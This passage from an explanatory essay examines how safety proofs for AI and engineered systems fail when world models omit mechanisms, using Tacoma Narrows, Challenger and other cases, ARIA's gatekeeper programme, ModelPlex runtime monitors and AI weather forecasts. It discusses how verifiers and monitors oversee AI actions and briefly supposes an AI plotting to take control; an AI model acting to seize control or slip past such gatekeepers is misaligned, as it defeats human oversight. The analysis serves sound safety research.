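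A true Level 4 model would have included the flutter, because a sound simplification has to allow for everything the air could do, but such a model is hard to build. Even the large simulation of the Tacoma bridge by Song and colleagues used unrealistically viscous air. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise this gap, and one of the challenges they set for other researchers is to measure and limit the errors that come from treating a physical system as a computation.

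### Every method rests on assumptions

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objected that even with a safety proof, someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, so "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He said that reality is partly unknown, and that he would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He still wants formal verification to be one of several methods used.

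Dalrymple and colleagues had answered this kind of objection in two ways. The first is that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and a world predictable enough for that is predictable enough to model. This may be right about an AI system that plots to take control, but it doesn't cover accidents. Moisseiff could predict very well how his bridge would carry traffic, but he was wrong about an effect he wasn't trying to bring about.

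Their stronger answer is that every way of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so regulators and other outsiders can challenge them. Hatfield-Dodds's alternative can also be incomplete, because people can only list the threats they think of.

Tacoma partly supports this answer. Reviewers could see the assumption that wind only pushes a deck sideways, and three of them repeated it. Writing an assumption down lets people object to it, but someone still has to know enough to do so. The assumption that nothing outside the model matters is harder to challenge because it isn't written in the model. People outside a project often know something relevant, so it makes sense to show the model to specialists in neighbouring fields.

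### Cheaper proofs and ARIA's change of direction

Proofs are becoming much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the firm Theorem in which the company's AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Work like this used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that had long gone unnoticed.

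According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points into the libraries and inputs below 64 megabytes, and they show only that a program finishes normally, without a crash or a memory error. They also assume a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. That is a much safer premise than a model of wind or borrowers, because people designed the processor and operating system and wrote down how they should behave.

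As proofs become easier to produce, their premises become the weak point. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Their employer sells help with this, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting them, because a faster verifier using the same incomplete model would still have approved the open bridge.

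The largest public programme in this area has reached a similar view. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder, began its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. ARIA hoped to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. In May 2026 the programme's director, Nora Ammann, published a new version of its plans, *Safeguarded AI*. AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA therefore moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools, and turned towards making society more resilient.

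The programme's initial focus is now cybersecurity. As the tools mature, Nora Ammann wants to apply them to physical systems in fields such as energy, transport and medical devices, either to check an AI system's recommendations or to certify an automatic controller together with a monitor and a backup. Incomplete physical models would be a good reason for starting with software, though the thesis does not give that reason.

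A safety proof based on an incomplete model can still show where the remaining risk lies. Nora Ammann writes that as proofs scale up, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which are what people most need to understand and audit. Part of the programme is developing ways for AI systems to help with that audit by pointing out hidden assumptions and counterexamples. For scientific models with uncertain causes, such as those of climate or epidemics, the thesis suggests that a verifier may have to settle for checking consistency instead of correctness.

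## Ways to allow for a mechanism the model leaves out

The verifier that approved the Tacoma bridge used a single world model, which had no term for flutter. Engineers can make a verifier more cautious in several ways, but most work only if someone has at least guessed what kind of effect might be missing.

### A correction term

A verifier can allow for the discrepancy term, δ, by approving an action only if it stays safe for every gap between model and reality up to some limit. In the Tacoma example, the model put the wind's push at 0.17 of what the designers had allowed for, and the specification permitted 0.5, so the verifier could approve the bridge even if it assumed the real push was almost three times the model's figure. This allowance would not have helped, because it covers only the sideways push, and the wind destroyed the deck by twisting it.

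Engineers usually estimate δ from past misfits, so δ helps most when test results already disagree with the model. The data behind Thiokol's erosion model for Challenger's O-rings were so scattered that a reasonable δ would have doubled the predicted maximum, and managers could no longer have called the erosion safe. At Hanford the measurements near zero power agreed with the calculation, so a δ estimated from them would have been close to zero.

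### Sets of rival models

A verifier can also check an action against several models and approve it only if it is safe under all of them. When the models give probabilities, they form a credal set, a set of probability distributions used when the evidence does not single out one. Suppose one expert thinks a bridge deck cannot flutter and another puts the chance at 40 per cent. If the first expert gets 99 per cent of the weight, the average is 0.4 per cent, which would pass a limit of 1 per cent. With a credal set, the verifier keeps both estimates and compares the worse one with the limit. Ammann wants ARIA's modelling tools to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, where one distribution is enough, and Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can justify a single probability.

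For the Tacoma bridge, the key quantity is the total damping of the twisting motion, which is the structure's own damping minus the damping that the wind cancels. As an example, a deck might twist 0.2 times a second, starting from a tilt of 0.1 degrees, with a specification that the road must never tilt by more than 5 degrees.

| Total damping ratio | What happens to the twist |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | Halves every 55 seconds |
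| 0.002 | Halves every 4.6 minutes |
| −0.002 | Reaches 5 degrees in 26 minutes |
| −0.01 | Reaches 5 degrees in 5 minutes |

If every model in the set has positive damping, the verifier approves the bridge, even if the set contains thousands of models with different cable tensions and deck weights. If the set also includes models with a damping ratio of −0.01, the proof fails and the bridge stays shut until somebody measures the damping in moving air. After the collapse, Dunn measured this on a short section of deck, and the damping changed sign at a wind speed of about 20 miles an hour. With that result in the model, the verifier could open the bridge in a wind of 10 miles an hour and close it at 50. Somebody would have needed to suspect that air could change the damping, but not to understand the vortices.

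A set of possible behaviours can sometimes cover an effect nobody has described. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by nondeterminism, which means listing everything they might do and requiring safety in every case. For the Millennium Bridge, the set would have included every possible timing of the walkers' sideways pushes. The worst case for 2,000 people is then the force of all 2,000 pushing in step, whereas the designers assumed random timing, which gave the force of about 45 people in step. A verifier using that set would have rejected the bridge, along with many footbridges that have never swayed.

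Very wide sets have this problem in general. If a set allows negative damping in any wind, every suspension bridge would have to close in a light breeze. Closing a bridge can also do harm, such as delaying ambulances, so with a wide enough set no option passes, including doing nothing.

One remedy is to start with a wide set of models and discard those that the evidence contradicts. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a way to do this for AI systems that learn by trial and error. At each step, the system may take only actions that are safe under every remaining model, and it then drops any model that conflicts with what happened. The method is provably safe if the starting set contains an accurate model. Observations never contradict that model, so it stays in the set and every action the system takes is safe under it.

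The rule can fail when the set lacks an accurate model, as Tacoma shows. The deck had at times stayed still in winds of up to 35 miles an hour, perhaps because its ties hindered twisting until a clamp slipped. A verifier whose flutter model put the critical speed at 20 miles an hour would have discarded that model on this evidence, and would have needed another in which flutter depends on the clamp. If the observations contradict every model in the set, the rule taken literally permits any action, because no model is left to rule it out. Programmers need to add a separate instruction to stop in that case.

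### Limits on the conditions of use

Engineers can also write the model's validated domain into the specification, so that the verifier rejects any action that would take the system outside it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this for world models derived from fundamental physics, restricting the models to conditions where current theories are known to be accurate. That limit would have prevented none of the nine failures, because known physics held in all of them. The useful limit is the range of conditions in which engineers have tested their own simplified model.

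The 53°F limit that Thiokol's engineers proposed was of this kind, and it would have stopped Challenger's launch. Orion's specification would have needed a minimum heating rate as well as a maximum, and the Millennium Bridge's would have needed a maximum crowd size. Neither the minimum heating rate nor the crowd limit was an obvious one to include.

The drawback is that the system can never do anything new. A rule against exceeding earlier proportions would have blocked Moisseiff's design for Tacoma, but a similar rule about span would also have blocked the George Washington Bridge, which far exceeded earlier spans and has stood since 1931.

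Some conditions are also outside anyone's control. A bank can stop buying mortgage securities when house prices fall, but it still owns the ones it bought while prices were rising. Similarly, engineers validate a driverless car for certain visibility and sensor quality, and the car has to keep checking on the road whether those conditions still hold (Zou, 2026, *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*).

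### ModelPlex

ModelPlex is a method from Carnegie Mellon University for checking a verified model against reality while the machine is running. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, accept that "any model we could possibly build necessarily deviates from the real world". Their method works as follows:

1. Engineers write down the decisions the controller may take and the equations for the motion that follows. They prove that the combination always stays safe.
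2. Software derives a formula from the model. The formula takes two successive sets of readings and is true only if the model allows the system to get from the first to the second. The derivation is itself a proof.
3. Before a control decision takes effect, the monitor checks that it is one the safety proof covers.
4. After each step, the monitor puts the new sensor readings into the formula.
5. If either check fails, a simple backup controller takes over, for example by braking.

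Take a falling ball and ignore air resistance. If h is its height and v its upward speed, readings taken t seconds apart must satisfy

v₁ = v₀ − g t and h₁ = h₀ + v₀ t − g t²/2

where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. A tenth of a second after somebody drops the ball, it should be moving at 0.98 metres a second and should have fallen 4.9 centimetres. If a gust holds it up, the readings don't fit and the monitor raises an alarm, even though the model has no term for wind. A monitor can therefore catch the effect of an omitted mechanism without anyone having thought of the mechanism.

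*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex with Simplex, an older method of monitoring a controller. ModelPlex also checks that the physical motion fits the model, and it comes with a proof that the monitor is correct. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the proofs to the program that runs on the machine and tried the result on ordinary robot hardware. They did not prove that the physical model was faithful, but used monitors to check this during operation.

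Real sensors are noisy, so checking their readings against exact equations would set off constant alarms. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) adapts the method to uncertain measurements. It also shows that the monitor detects a departure from the model as early as possible, and that the system can recover if the backup acts at once. But this guarantee of recovery relies on the model, which the alarm has just shown to be wrong.

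### Would an alarm have left time to act?

| Case | What a monitor could have detected | Time left to act |
|---|---|---|
| Tacoma Narrows | Vertical waves, then twisting | Four months, then about an hour |
| Electra | An engine vibrating too slowly | Probably very little |
| Hanford | Loss of neutrons at steady power | Hours |
| Castle Bravo | Too large an explosion | None |
| Challenger | Smoke from the joint | About 72 seconds |
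| Millennium Bridge | Growing sideways sway | Minutes |
| Mortgage ratings | More defaults than predicted | Months |
| Value-at-risk | Losses far beyond the estimate | Days |
| Orion | Pieces leaving the shield | Minutes |

Time helps only if people can use it to do something safe. The people on the Millennium Bridge could walk off, and Hanford's operators could run the reactor at low power. Challenger's crew could not shut down a solid-fuel booster, and a capsule already re-entering the atmosphere has to complete its descent. In the credit markets, the obvious response to an alarm was to sell, and mass selling was one of the mechanisms the models left out.

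Tacoma also shows the problem of false alarms. A monitor comparing the deck's height with the predicted sag would have raised alarms from the first weeks, because the deck moved in vertical waves that did no serious damage. The bridge authority would have had to close a new bridge for months or widen the monitor's tolerance. NASA widened its tolerance for O-ring damage before the Challenger accident. An alarm triggered by the deck's twisting on the last morning would have left an hour, which was enough time to clear the bridge but not to save it.

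### Margins and small steps

Engineers can add a general margin without guessing what the model leaves out, but it helps only if the unknown effect draws on the quantity held in reserve. Hanford's spare fuel helped because it could offset the effect of xenon. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge had a large reserve of strength against steady wind, but it needed a reserve of damping or of stiffness against twisting.

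Testing in small steps limits the damage from an omitted mechanism, even if nobody predicted it. Suppose NASA had allowed each launch to be at most 5°F colder than the coldest flight without field-joint damage. That flight was at 66°F, so the limit would have been 61°F and Challenger would have stayed on the ground. The rule would also have caused many winter delays. Flying Artemis I with nobody on board was also a step of this kind.

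If the failure has a threshold, small steps also require somebody to measure the quantity that the unknown effect reduces. On the north span of the Millennium Bridge, Arup's formula gives a critical number of 73 walkers. It predicts that 73 per cent of the damping remains with 20 people on the span and 45 per cent with 40. An engineer who had measured those two values could have extended a straight line through them to predict trouble at about 73 walkers, without knowing why walkers reduce damping. The actual test reached 166 walkers, so that estimate would have been too low, but it would have shown the danger.

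Approving an AI system's actions a few at a time works the same way. It takes time, and it works only if people can survive the first bad result.

### Searching for the missing mechanism

Asking outsiders to look for omissions costs less than a bridge failure. It works best if the outsiders have different expertise. Three of Moisseiff's reviewers shared his assumption about wind, but an aerodynamicist might have asked for a wind-tunnel test.

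AI systems are trained on text from many fields, so they might be good at finding a relevant mechanism that people in a neighbouring profession already know about. The clearest evidence so far is from software, where Claude found old bugs while writing proofs. But those bugs were in code that Claude could read, while an omitted mechanism is missing from the engineering model. The nine historical cases would make a poor test, because any current AI system has been trained on accounts of them. A better test would use unpublished designs whose flaws engineers found later.

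Weather forecasting offers indirect evidence. Meteorologists have long thought that a tropical cyclone's strength depends heavily on small-scale processes near its centre, and that forecasting it therefore needs a very fine grid. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) trained a model on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. Its inputs were far coarser than those of the specialised US hurricane model, yet it forecast storm strength better, giving at least a day of extra warning. The result showed that coarse data contained information about storm strength that specialists had not recognised, though it did not identify a missing cause.

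### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Accurate predictions from a learned model do not establish that the network has learned the mechanism, although the model seems to avoid the main weakness of a low-parameter model because nobody has to list the mechanisms beforehand.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. It had 109 million adjustable numbers. On new solar systems its predictions scored above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Newton's law of gravitation, which generated the orbits, has a single constant, G:

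F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

In Newton's law of gravitation, F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. To see whether the network had found anything like this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict forces, then searched for the formula that best described its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. In one of them, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search produced Newton's law every time.

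Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to the set-up. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 labels, with nothing to indicate which labels were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and gave the network only the last two positions, which is all Newton's laws require. They could then read the gravitational force from its internal activity almost perfectly. A network given 100 positions mainly encoded the shape of the ellipse, which is how Kepler described orbits.

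The network that fitted ellipses also made better predictions, so anyone choosing between the two networks by accuracy would have picked it. An ellipse no longer describes the orbit when a second star pulls on the planet, and tests with one star cannot reveal that failure. Liu and colleagues knew two positions were enough because they knew Newton's laws, so their remedy relied on prior knowledge, as the discrepancy term did.

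### Storms and heat beyond the record

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained the AI weather model FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015, but deliberately omitted samples with tropical cyclones of roughly Category 3 or above. For comparison, they also trained versions on all the data, on data with the same amount removed at random, and on data with strong storms removed from only one ocean basin. They trained each of the five versions five times and tested the resulting 25 models on 20 Category 5 storms from later years.

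Stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centres. The pressure in the real storms fell below 970 hectopascals, but forecasts from the models trained without strong cyclones barely went below 980. When the forecast began with a strong storm, these models predicted that it would weaken. Yet they forecast everyday weather about as well as the other models, so ordinary validation would have passed them. Models trained without strong storms from only one basin did much better in that basin, which suggests that they could apply what they had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

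In April 2024 Dubai received about 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, though the most in the AI models' training data for that area was 33. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of the three models tested forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. Similar storms with as much rain had occurred elsewhere in the training data, which may explain the success. The study found no sign that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms.

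Newer results on record heat favour AI more strongly. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared two AI systems with the leading European physics-based system for 2022. Each system produced an ensemble, a group of forecasts covering a range of possible outcomes. Between 39 and 45 per cent of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for the AI system WeatherNext 2. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI ensembles and found that as the margin over the old record increased, their advantage grew for heat but shrank for strong winds.

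Earlier work found that AI models underestimated records, but it mostly tested models that issue one forecast and learn to predict the average outcome. Suppose 38 and 42 degrees are equally likely. The best average forecast is 40, which will look 2 degrees too low if it is checked only on days that reached 42. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) confirms that the ranking of AI and physics-based models depends heavily on the measure. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that even single AI forecasts often carried more information about extremes than physics-based ones, once such systematic errors were corrected.

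The heat studies disagree about the physics-based ensemble. Wessel and colleagues found that it predicted too few heat records, whereas Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted too many of the most extreme ones. The two studies used different main datasets as the truth, which may explain some of the disagreement. For tropical cyclones, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI model FGN predicted storm positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025, but underestimated peak winds.

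Together these results are good evidence that AI models can beat physics-based ones outside the local record, but weaker evidence about omitted mechanisms. A record temperature for one place and month is often ordinary somewhere else, and the training data included the physics of heatwaves. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in all regions from the training data, the network had nothing similar to learn from and failed to forecast them.

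### Learned corrections to known equations

A low-parameter model leaves out mechanisms its makers did not think of, whereas a learned model's omissions come from gaps in its training data. A reader can see that Melan's equation has no term for twisting, but nobody can find such a gap by reading the 109 million parameters of a learned model. But a network trained on wind-tunnel measurements of a bridge deck would have picked up the negative damping whether or not its makers expected it.

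Hybrids keep the known equations and add a correction learned from their past errors:

prediction = physical model + learned correction

The correction is an estimate of the discrepancy, δ. Wessel and colleagues tested a simple version, a standard statistical adjustment to the physics-based ensemble. It reduced the share of record temperatures above every forecast from 39–45 per cent to 9–16 per cent, about as low as for the AI systems. But records occurred only 72 per cent as often as the adjusted forecasts predicted, and the AI systems still had better overall scores for extremes. Alet and colleagues report that earlier combinations of AI and physics-based models improved cyclone forecasts but did not match the best operational systems.

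A hybrid is useful to a verifier because people can audit the physical part and limit the size of the correction. But the correction still has to come from data in which the missing mechanism was active. Engineers could have learned a very accurate correction to deflection theory from thousands of bridges under traffic without capturing anything about flutter.
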